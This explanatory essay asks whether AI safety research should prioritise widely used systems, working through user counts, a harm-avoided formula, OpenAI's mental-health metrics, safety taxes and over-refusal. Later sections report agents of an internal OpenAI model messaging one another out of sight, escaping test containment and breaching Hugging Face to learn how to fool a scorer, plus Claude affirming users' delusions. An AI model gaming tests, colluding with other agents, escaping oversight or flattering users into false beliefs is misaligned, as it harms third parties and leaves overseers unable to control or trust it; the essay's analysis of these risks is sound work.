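# Should AI safety research go to widely used systems? Reach, risk and the cost of safeguards

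## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety work is research or engineering meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because the system pursues aims its developer did not intend. This work can't cover every system at once, so researchers, their funders and their employers have to choose which systems to prioritize. One proposal is to prioritize the systems with the greatest reach, meaning how many people use a system and how much they use it. The opposite proposal is to prioritize systems with few users, such as research prototypes and unreleased models, because the worst dangers may appear there.

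A team of researchers has one more year of safety work to give to one of two AI assistants. The first is nearly harmless, and nobody uses it. The second is moderately safe and has a billion users. It usually answers well, but it sometimes gets a drug dose wrong or helps a swindler polish a letter. The number of users favors working on the second, because fixing a fault in an assistant nobody uses protects no one. But the choice also depends on facts the example leaves out. Perhaps hundreds of engineers already work on the popular assistant, and another year of work would add little. Perhaps its developer could copy over in an afternoon whatever the team worked out on the unused one. And a model with almost no users isn't always nearly harmless, since an unreleased model might be able to break into computer networks.

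A related question is how much safety, if any, a developer should give up to keep its users. A developer can often make a popular product safer by having it refuse more requests, but some users may then leave for a product that refuses less.

### Safety work and safeguards

In most safety work, researchers try to provoke bad behaviour before outsiders do (red teaming), retrain the model to make that behaviour rarer, examine the model's inner workings to find what causes it, and build monitors that watch the model in use. Their aims differ, and some want fewer wrong answers about medicine. In *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a team at Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, says its purpose is to prevent catastrophes such as mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control. A harm is catastrophic in this sense if a single event outweighs a great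 many ordinary harms. Total ordinary harm grows with the number of users, but catastrophic harm may not.

A safeguard is any measure that limits what a system will do, or for whom, such as a trained refusal, a filter on requests and answers, or an age limit. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document of principles that it uses in training. Fortune (2026) reported that the constitution included hard constraints, such as a ban on meaningful help with bioweapons attacks. Some safety work doesn't add a safeguard. For example, training a model to get drug doses right makes it safer without making it refuse anything.

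Safeguards can cause over-refusal, which means refusing or downgrading a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a nurse who asks what quantity of a painkiller is fatal might be given the number of a crisis line. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an earlier Anthropic assistant that often declined controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after a single objectionable request. The paper traces this to the crowdworkers who rated the assistant's answers. They had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests, and the assistant learned to be evasive too broadly. The newer constitution, as reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), lists refusing a reasonable request because of possible but very unlikely harms as an unwanted behaviour.

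### From training to public release

A developer trains a model by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, using enormous amounts of text and then examples and ratings of the behaviour it wants. Staff test the result. During or after testing, the developer usually starts using the model for its own research and engineering, and may continue to do so even if it never releases the model to the public. It may next give access to a limited group of outsiders, and then release the model publicly through an app or an API, a programming interface on which other companies build their own products. Some developers also publish the parameters. Anyone can download and run such an open-weight model without the developer's supervision.

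Google and OpenAI had models at several of these stages in autumn 2026. Google used Gemini 4 Argon internally while also offering it to outside developers. Its chief executive said the Chrome, Ads and Search teams used the model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. A stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, ranked first on Artificial Analysis's capability index. Google opened it only to a small group of cybersecurity specialists and set no date for wider access, according to Infobae's *Gemini superó los 1.000 millones de usuarios* (2026). Mesazhi's *Sa njerëz e shfrytëzojnë ChatGPT gjatë javës?* reported that OpenAI abandoned the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model too often went beyond its set scope in tests, and that the company presented GPT-6.1 Sol, which it says follows instructions better.

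A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Carbon was a frontier model on the day it launched but had hardly any users, so capability is a poor guide to reach.

### How large reach is

In September 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. It gave the same figure in early December, when it also disclosed more than 100 million paying customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). In November 2023, OpenAI had announced 100 million weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

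Other developers count differently. Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, up 350 million in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), but a monthly count includes people who opened the app only once in that month. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November, according to Mediasat, but did not separate consumers from businesses, and one business account may serve a whole office. These figures are safest to use as orders of magnitude. A research prototype might have a dozen users, and ChatGPT has about a hundred million times as many.

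User counts also don't measure how much each person uses a system. OpenAI's "dots" are agents, meaning systems that take actions as well as answer questions. A dot is always on, monitors its user's connected email and calendar, and browses websites from its own cloud computer. Its owner counts as one weekly user, as does someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe on Sundays. Traffic is another measure. Google's API handles nearly 32 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute by Rijo's figures, or about 46 trillion a day. Some of that presumably passes through other companies' products, whose users aren't included in counts of Gemini app users.

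### Which system, and whose

"Work on widely used systems" can be advice about which system to study, which system to apply the results to, or which organisation to work for. People often confuse these. A university researcher might study a small open-weight model on her own machine and publish a method that OpenAI then builds into ChatGPT. The model she studied has almost no users and she has never worked for OpenAI, but ChatGPT has more than a billion users. Her work went to a widely used system in the second sense, which is the one that matters most to users.

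The number of users matters most directly for which system a safety result is eventually applied to. Whether the research must also be done on that system depends on transfer, meaning whether developers adopt a safety method developed on one system and whether it then works on theirs. Sometimes the research has to be done on a different system because the one meant to benefit does not exist yet. In *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, Anthropic's alignment team asks what research today will help developers make their future systems safe. For that purpose, every model now available is a stand-in for a future one, regardless of how many people use it.

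Where a safety researcher should work is a separate question. Someone inside a frontier developer can examine unreleased models and may be able to put a fix into the product directly. But she also contributes to a company whose main business is building more capable models, and some critics think the harm in that outweighs anything she could achieve there. Their opponents reply that outside research is wasted if nobody inside knows how to apply it. People on either side can still think that safety results should go first to the most popular products.

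### What "isolated" can mean

The word "isolated", often used as the opposite of "widely used", is just as ambiguous. It can mean that a system has few users, that it is cut off from the outside world, or that it is weak. Gemini 4 Carbon had few users at its launch but was far from weak. An email spam filter is weak compared with a frontier model, yet it filters messages for an enormous number of people. A system with few users may also be connected to the outside world. A developer's engineers may give an internal model access to the company's code and to the internet, and agents have left test environments that were supposed to contain them.

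The clearest example of a system that is cut off without being weak is imaginary. The entry *Relevant limited AI* on Arbital, a website where alignment researchers set out their ideas, describes a machine with a superhuman ability to prove theorems. The machine sits in a shielded box and can only pass proofs to a simple checking program. The program reports a 1 if the proof holds and a 0 if it does not, then throws the proof away. If nothing can trick the checker, people outside reliably learn which theorems are provable and learn nothing else from the machine.

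### Safe, and useful enough to matter

The entry accepts that such a machine might be safe, but objects that nobody has a plan for averting an AI catastrophe that needs only a list of provable theorems. It adds that humanity is not coordinated enough to build only this kind of AI, so more dangerous systems would arrive anyway. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, likewise notes that one can avoid an AI takeover by locking a superintelligent system in a box and never interacting with it. He does not count that as a solution, because he also wants the system's benefits. *Bounded AI might be viable* restates the aim as a range of capability high enough to deliver a good part of those benefits but too low to bring the central catastrophic risks.

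Developers of consumer products separately reached a similar conclusion. *Constitutional AI* notes that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but "completely useless", and Anthropic's constitution for Claude holds that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe. Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to take this view because it sells an assistant, but the point does not depend on who makes it.

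However, "useful" has a different meaning in each of these claims. For Anthropic, a useful system helps its users and the wider world. In the Arbital entry, a useful system changes humanity's position with respect to dangerous AI. An assistant with a billion satisfied users could be helpful in the everyday sense without changing that position, and a model used by a few dozen safety researchers could conceivably change it without being helpful in the everyday sense.

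Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, put the idea in economic terms in an early essay, Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. He measures a system's efficiency against the cheapest system that can do the same task, so a system at 50% efficiency costs twice as much as the cheapest one. He measures safety by the share of the system's output that the user captures; the rest goes to whatever other ends the system pursues. In his simple model, output is proportional to efficiency, so the user receives efficiency multiplied by safety. Suppose a perfectly safe system runs at 90% efficiency and a rival runs at 100% but diverts 5% of its output. The safe system gives its user 0.90 and the rival gives 0.95, so a user who cares only about his own returns chooses the rival. If the rival diverted 15%, it would give him 0.85, and the same user would choose the safe system.

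The 5% accumulates in the service of ends that no user chose, and if unsafe systems are much more productive, the resources invested in them compound faster than everything else. Christiano estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply the relative influence of those resources by somewhere between 30 and 1,000 in a decade. He thinks there is a good chance that society could cope with a 10% gap in efficiency between safe and unsafe systems, through regulation or informal cooperation among researchers, but that it probably could not cope with a tenfold gap. He offers these figures as guesses, but they imply that raising safe systems from 10% to 90% efficiency is worth more than raising them from 1% to 10%, and that the last few points before 100% matter much less.

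A safety tax, also called an alignment tax, is the capability, money, speed or time lost by adding a safeguard, or the requests the safeguard wrongly refuses. markovial and Dakara describe two extremes in the Alignment Forum's entry on the term. At one, making a system safe loses nothing, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version. At the other, making the system safe removes all its usefulness.

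The same entry credits Christiano with two ways of dealing with the tax. Companies and governments can be willing to accept it, or research can reduce it until developers will accept it without much urging. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, expected much of the tax to be delay, because a careful project must write extra code and run extra tests, and cannot always take the fastest route.

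Both men had future, far more powerful systems in mind. Applying the reasoning to a chatbot also requires accounting for its users, who can switch to another product in a minute. Displacement occurs when users leave a guarded product for a less guarded one. The model of efficiency and safety cannot show whether many would do so, because that depends on how users behave.

### The argument for following reach

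With these terms in place, the case for giving the year to the popular assistant rests on four premises.

1. **Harm grows with use.** The more people use a system, and the more they use it, the more harm each of its faults does, and the more harm a repair prevents.
2. **Effort there is not already sufficient.** What counts is marginal value, the good done by one more unit of effort given the effort already being made, and on popular systems this remains high.
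3. **Results do not spread by themselves.** A method developed on a prototype will not reach popular products, or will not work on them, unless somebody does the work there.
4. **Safeguards that cost users defeat their purpose.** If a strict safeguard sends people to a less guarded product, the harm moves with them and may grow.

The premises play different roles in the argument. Someone who rejects the claim about spreading can agree that popular products matter most and still do all her research on a prototype, confident that the results will carry over to those products. The claim about sufficient effort can be true of one kind of fault and false of another in the same product, since a developer may have a large team working on fraud and nobody working on flattery. The claim about use doesn't specify which kinds of harm it covers. It is easy to believe for wrong drug doses, but harder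 to believe for a catastrophe that a single user could set off, or that could begin during internal use, before the system has any outside users.

The claim about safeguards matters more for how to spend the year than for which systems to work on. Anyone who accepts it will work on lowering the safety tax, or on repairs that users never notice, before adding refusals. A company with a popular product would also like this claim to be true more than any of the others, because it would make keeping customers a contribution to safety. That is a reason to want evidence of what users do when a product becomes stricter, though it doesn't count against the claim itself.

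## How the number of users multiplies the value of a safety improvement

If harm grows with use, the value of repairing a fault is the product of six numbers:

Harm avoided = N × p × Δr × c × s × k

- N is the number of people who use the system in a given period, such as a week.
- p is the share of them who are in the situation where the fault matters. For a fault in how a chatbot answers suicidal people, p is the share of users who show in conversation that they are suicidal.
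- Δr is the fall in the share of those people who get a bad response, in percentage points.
- c is the chance that a bad response causes harm that a good response would have prevented.
- s is the severity of that harm, for example in years of healthy life lost.
- k is the share of the improvement that would not have happened anyway.

A developer can read N from its logs and estimate p by searching a sample of conversations for signs of the situation. To estimate Δr, it can give two versions of a model to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the replies. Estimating c is much harder, because the developer must find out what happened to people after they closed the app. Health economists have scales for s. Nobody can observe k directly, since it depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. If the developer would have made the same repair three months later, only those three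 months of benefit count.

Reach enters the formula only through N. The other factors can differ from one product to another, and if any of them is close enough to zero, a safety improvement is worth little even with a billion users. The formula also covers only harm that happens to users one at a time, so it leaves out harm that one user could do to millions.

### A worked example

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which makes 1.2 million people a week, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* worked out. Suppose an update lowers the share of them who get a poor reply by two percentage points. It then changes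 the conversations of about 24,000 people a week:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 × 0.02 = 24,000

A product with 10,000 users and the same share of people at risk would have 15 at-risk users in a week. The same update would change 0.3 conversations a week, or about one every three weeks. The 80,000-fold difference comes entirely from the number of users, N.

The two percentage points are invented. OpenAI reported its improvement only as a relative fall, and converting that into a number of people requires the starting rate. A 65% cut equals two points if about 3% of people got a poor reply before the update. If only 0.3% did, the same cut equals 0.2 points and changes about 2,300 people's conversations a week. If 20% did, it changes 156,000 people's conversations a week.

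The 0.15% is uncertain too, because the situation is rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the people with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag about 10,000, so counting the flags would give a p of 1.1% instead of 0.15%. A developer that knows how often its detector errs can correct for this. OpenAI warns that its estimates may still change significantly as its methods improve.

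N should count only the people whose version of the product changed, and someone who talks to ChatGPT aloud may be using a different model from someone who types. In a system card (a developer's safety document for a new model) on its voice models, OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 0.84 on spoken mental-health tests, while the voice model used for comparison scored 0.57. Fixing the text model would not necessarily have helped people using that lower-scoring voice model.

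### How OpenAI measured its improvement

OpenAI's main claim is that its 3 October 2025 update made poor replies 65% to 80% less common than in the 15 August version of GPT-5. OpenAI counts a reply as poor if it does not fully comply with the company's own written guides to these conversations, so the category may include clumsy replies as well as dangerous ones. The company also tested both versions on deliberately hard conversations and asked clinicians to compare the new model with GPT-4o, an older one.

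| Area | Share of weekly users | Fall in poor replies in live traffic | Share of acceptable replies in hard tests, August to October | Clinicians' count of undesired replies, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% fewer |

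OpenAI doesn't give a sample size for live traffic or say who graded those replies. Language models graded the hard tests, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). For the comparison with GPT-4o, psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies and agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. That level of disagreement limits how closely any grader, human or not, can match expert judgment, and it means that whether a reply counts as poor depends partly on whose judgment the developer adopts.

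These percentages can't be combined into a single record of improvement. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) had already claimed in August that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal replies in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o. A 25% cut followed by a 65% cut makes a total cut of 74%, but the clinicians, who rated hard conversations about psychosis and similar emergencies, found a cut of 39%. Both figures may be right about the conversations they describe, but they can't measure the same thing.

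### Why test scores and user numbers don't multiply

The rise from 27% to 92% in the psychosis tests can't tell us how many of the 560,000 people a week who show possible signs of psychosis or mania got a better reply. OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models were failing, so the old model's low score is partly a result of how the company chose the questions. OpenAI says that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. Applying the 65-point rise to all 560,000 people would mean that 364,000 of them got a better reply, but this assumes that nearly three-quarters of them were getting bad replies in August, and nothing OpenAI published supports that.

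There is also no fixed ratio between improvement in the tests and improvement in live traffic. For psychosis, failures fell by 89% in the tests and by a reported 65% in live traffic. For suicide and self-harm, they fell by 61% in the tests and again by a reported 65% in live traffic.

A month later the two kinds of measurement moved in opposite directions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883 on the hard mental-health test, down from 0.944 for the October model. In early trials on live users, the new model seemed slightly better, though with low statistical confidence. Few real conversations resemble the test conversations, which are typically very long and which OpenAI seeds with bad replies from earlier models to see whether the new model continues in the same way.

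Live trials have the opposite weakness, because bad replies are rare. In a trial with 500,000 users on each version, each group would contain about 750 people with signs of suicidal planning. If 3% of them got a poor reply from one version and 2% from the other, the counts would be about 23 and 15, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. A product with 10,000 users could not run the trial. So wide use raises the value of a repair and also makes it possible for a developer to find out whether the repair worked.

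The hard tests still matter because some bad replies are more likely to cause harm than others. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken over long exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. A person who has spent hours in such a conversation may be in much more danger than the average user who gets a poor reply. If so, averaging over all traffic would understate the value of fixing safeguards in long conversations.

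### Later figures and outside tests

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If 0.15% of them still showed signs of suicidal planning, that was 1.35 million people a week. The same share of the 1.2 billion users OpenAI claimed in September 2026 would be 1.8 million. It is unclear whether the share stayed the same, because OpenAI's updates of February and May 2026 give no new estimate.

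The May update, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI says that on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% across several conversations. It reports a 50% improvement within a single long conversation. These results come from internal tests on hard cases, and a 50% improvement could mean a rise in the share of safe responses from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

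Successive releases showed less improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports tests in which a simulated user reacts to each reply, which lets the conversation go wrong in new ways. GPT-5.5 Instant did about as well as GPT-5.3 Instant. Trials on live users showed no increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI said it would investigate the disparities between its tests and those trials. The blogger Zvi's *GPT 5.5* likewise found no improvement in the larger GPT-5.5's results on mental health or self-harm. On a separate set of hard self-harm prompts, OpenAI's instant models scored 0.836, 0.936, 0.884 and 0.878 in order of release. A safety improvement avoids harm only as long as later versions keep it, so one that the next model loses benefits N users for a few months rather than years.

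Nearly all of these numbers come from the company that sells the product. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the GPT-5.1 document gives "vanishingly little detail" about what OpenAI's benchmark measures. A developer that writes the guide, picks the conversations, trains the grader and publishes the score has many chances to make its product look better than it is without lying.

Outside tests are a partial check, and they are less encouraging. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several OpenAI models, found a trade-off in mental-health scenarios. GPT-5-mini, a small model of the next generation, scored 8.95 out of 10 for detecting a crisis, compared with 8.03 for GPT-4o. But it scored lower on the safety of its advice, with 9.28 compared with 9.79 overall and 7.64 compared with 9.68 in a scenario about panic attacks. A test that measures only missed crises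 would show just the improvement, but the Δr in the formula has to be a net figure, with any new faults subtracted.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) compares OpenAI's models with Ash, a chatbot made for mental-health support. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, 12% of GPT-5's responses were harmful, compared with 44% of GPT-5.1's, 29% of GPT-5.2's and 0.4% of Ash's. OpenAI's figures show GPT-5.1 Instant doing slightly better on suicidal intent than the October model. The two sources use different prompts and definitions of a bad response, so both results could be right, but they would give opposite signs for Δr in the formula.

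*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a procedure that would leave developers less room to grade their own models generously. Three clinicians employed by Spring Health, a mental-health company, each rated 90 simulated conversations without knowing whether the replies came from GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. A regulator could repeat this with every release. It would improve the grading but wouldn't supply the missing rate in ordinary traffic, which only the developer can measure.

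### Conversations that undermine users' judgment

Suicidal planning is rare and extreme. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a subtler harm. They use the term "disempowerment potential" for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that are not their own, or act against their values. Both lead authors work at Anthropic and the conversations were with Claude, so this was also a case of a developer studying its own product.

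The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one step of a human's. That is a loose standard on such a short scale, and the researchers say their rates are not precise.

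Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In typical cases, Claude agreed with users that there was a plot against them or that they were prophets. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

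They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, so their study comes closer to measuring c than OpenAI's figures do. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or filed documents because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's advice in ways they seemed to regret, often by sending a message it had drafted. The researchers grouped 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs. If those were all the conversations of that kind in the sample, about one in ten led to a false belief that was visible in the text.

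That tenth could be too low a value for c. The researchers think their counts are probably a lower bound, because they saw each conversation in isolation and few people come back to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice. It could also be too high, because c includes only harm that a better reply would have prevented, and someone already convinced that they were being followed might have kept believing it whatever Claude wrote.

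Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, and a fault that users like is less likely to be fixed without an extra researcher. Work on it may therefore have a higher k than work on replies to suicidal people, even if each case does less damage. OpenAI had strong reasons to improve those replies with or without an extra researcher, because by February 2026 it was facing a group of lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health.

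The researchers also sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The rate of moderate or severe cases rose over that year, even within the riskiest topics. The cause is unclear, since the mix of users who leave ratings may have changed. If the rise is real, harm grew faster than the number of users.

### From a bad reply to harm

The 24,000 people in the worked example had a different conversation, but far fewer would have been saved from serious harm. The update would prevent about 1,250 cases of serious harm a year if one poor reply in 1,000 led to it, and about 12 if one in 100,000 did. We can't tell from OpenAI's data which rate is closer to the true one.

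Many of the 1.2 million suicidal users would be suicidal if ChatGPT did not exist, and some may be better off for having it to talk to, so their number doesn't measure the harm ChatGPT causes. The newsletter Platformer compared OpenAI's figures with the American background rate. In 2024, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide.

We may not know c for a long time, because it is hard to measure the effect of something when nearly everyone is exposed to it. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) imagined a country where everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers who compared the sick with the healthy would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because they would find only differences in susceptibility. Similarly, if almost every young adult uses much the same assistant, comparing those who come to harm with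 those who don't will show who is vulnerable but tell us little about the assistant. Developers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning model versions and following up with the users, but they would need a great many users and their consent.

If two products have the same fault and similar users, c and s cancel, so the ratio of 24,000 to 0.3 holds whatever their values. They don't cancel when the choice is between fixing replies to suicidal users and fixing wrong drug doses, or between a year of safety work and a year of funding for crisis lines. The formula can therefore rank products for a given fault with some confidence, but its ranking of different faults is only as good as the guesses for c and s, which nobody has measured.

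### Many people at small risk

Rose also made the classic argument that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. Women under 30 had a low risk of bearing a child with Down's syndrome, about 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all births and so 51% of the affected children. Women of 40 and over had a risk about 20 to 50 times higher but only 13% of the affected children, because they had 1% of the births. Rose favoured measures that lower everyone's risk a little, alongside measures aimed at those in most danger. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the philosopher Stephen John gives minimum alcohol prices and routine statins as examples of measures for everyone, and notes that they are controversial and do little for each individual.

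The same arithmetic applies here, but the pattern of risk has to be checked each time. In Rose's example, the large group at low risk produced most of the cases, and that may not hold within a single product. Software development was the largest group of Claude conversations, at about 40%, and fewer than 1% of its conversations had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, so that group would produce at least as many such conversations as software development even if it made up only 5% of the total.

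Within a product, though, the developer hardly has to choose between protecting everyone and protecting those most at risk. Public-health campaigns struggle because each person has to change a habit for a benefit they will probably never notice. A model update reaches all users without any effort on their part, and it can change only the conversations that show signs of danger. Rose's caution about side effects still applies. He cites a trial of a cholesterol drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications struck only about one person in 1,000 a year. If an update protected 24,000 people but gave slightly worse medical advice to one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users, 80,000 people would get slightly worse advice.

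The choice between products remains, and users of a small companion app may run a far higher risk than users of a general assistant. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes a test of four models on 2,160 simulated mental-health crises. In the suicide scenarios, 91.9% of GPT-5's responses improved the situation, so at most 8.1% made it worse. Sao10k Euryale, an open-weight model popular for role play, made the situation worse in 58.7% of its responses, at least seven times GPT-5's rate.

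Suppose an app has 2 million users, one four-hundredth of ChatGPT's 800 million, and its model is seven times as likely as ChatGPT to give a suicidal user a harmful reply. For the app to do as much total harm as ChatGPT, its users would have to be almost 60 times as likely to be suicidal, with more than 8% of them showing signs of planning suicide in any given week. That seems unlikely unless the app is aimed at people in crisis. With 20 million users, about 0.9% would be enough, which is plausible for an app that sells companionship to lonely people.

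## Dangerous systems with few users

A chatbot can give a bad reply only to someone who is using it, so the harm it does grows with the number of users. An agent that works on a computer for hours can also damage systems belonging to people who have never used it. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had done this during testing or training, and some of the models had no outside users.

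### Capability and reach

Capability and reach vary independently, and real systems fill all four combinations.

| | Few users | Many users |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A boat-racing game agent from about a decade ago | Gmail's spam filter |
| Among the most capable | An internal OpenAI research model, July 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT, November 2026 |

The harm-avoided formula works well for the two systems with many users. A spam filter that loses one important email in a million still loses many of them. Exame (2026) reported that OpenAI began offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT on 23 November. A small fault in it could affect very many people.

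The two systems with few users had a similar fault but did very different amounts of damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites the boat-racing agent as an old case of reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Instead of finishing the race, the agent learned to collect the same targets over and over. The research model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, also cheated for a score. Unlike the boat, which could only go round in circles, it could find and exploit security flaws, and in July its agents broke into another company.

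### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI never intended to release Internal Model 1. In the second week of July it ran the model, along with others, on a test called ExploitGym, in which agents have to exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests frontier models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group.

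One of the models involved in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also available to the public. According to Greenblatt (2026), it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and the internal model was the main one.

By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. They copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

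The agents did all this to pass a test. Many had been given tasks with no solution, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Most already had the answer they needed, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it too. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

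Hugging Face caught the intrusion first. It told the police and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, 68 days after an agent in training left the first message for other agents. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed such messages and unauthorized internet access. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI then quarantined the model, delayed its largest training runs and moved staff to security and alignment.

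The outside investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. Their remit did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the security compromise. The reported number of agents therefore has some independent support, but OpenAI is the main source for what went wrong with its safeguards.

### Other incidents in 2026

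Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their models reached real organisations during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when a research model in training gained limited internet access. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, describes an agent that reached a public chatbot service during a training task. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's report on the company's later account.

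California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That count is an allegation, and it doesn't measure how serious the other 79 incidents were.

### What the risk depends on

If the number of users doesn't determine this kind of harm, something else must. A rough model for agents that work without supervision is:

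Expected harm = H × r × d × T

- H is the number of hours that agents work unsupervised.
- r is the chance, in any one hour, that an agent starts doing something harmful that nobody asked for.
- d is the damage it does per day while it continues, which depends on its capability and its permissions.
- T is the number of days until someone notices and stops it.

A small group of staff can produce a very large H. If each of the 700 agents in the attack worked on it for 24 hours, they worked a total of 16,800 hours, which is more than eight years of full-time work for one person.

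After the breach, OpenAI measured something close to r by testing how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. At that ratio, 120,000 agents with those protections would together misbehave about as often as 1,200 without them. This is OpenAI's own result on one test, and the effect may be smaller elsewhere. But it suggests that having few users made the internal model more dangerous, because OpenAI had built strong protections for its customers and hadn't applied them all to its own tests.

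AI agents also tend to have wider permissions inside the company that develops them. An outside customer's agent usually works with that customer's files. OpenAI's staff can give an internal model access to Slack (the company's messaging system), code and internal infrastructure, and the company acknowledges that this raises the risk, according to IT之家.

The formula assumes that damage builds up at a constant rate, but in July it accelerated. More than 50 agents had joined the message board within a few hours of its first message, and about 700 were attacking Hugging Face three days later. When damage accelerates, halving T prevents more than half of it. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring, software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, wasn't running on those tests. OpenAI says the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

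Since then OpenAI has shortened the time between an alert and a stop. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. IT之家 reports that a new control system can then cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of the order. Neither change would have helped much in July without an earlier alert, because OpenAI's own alarm came eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face.

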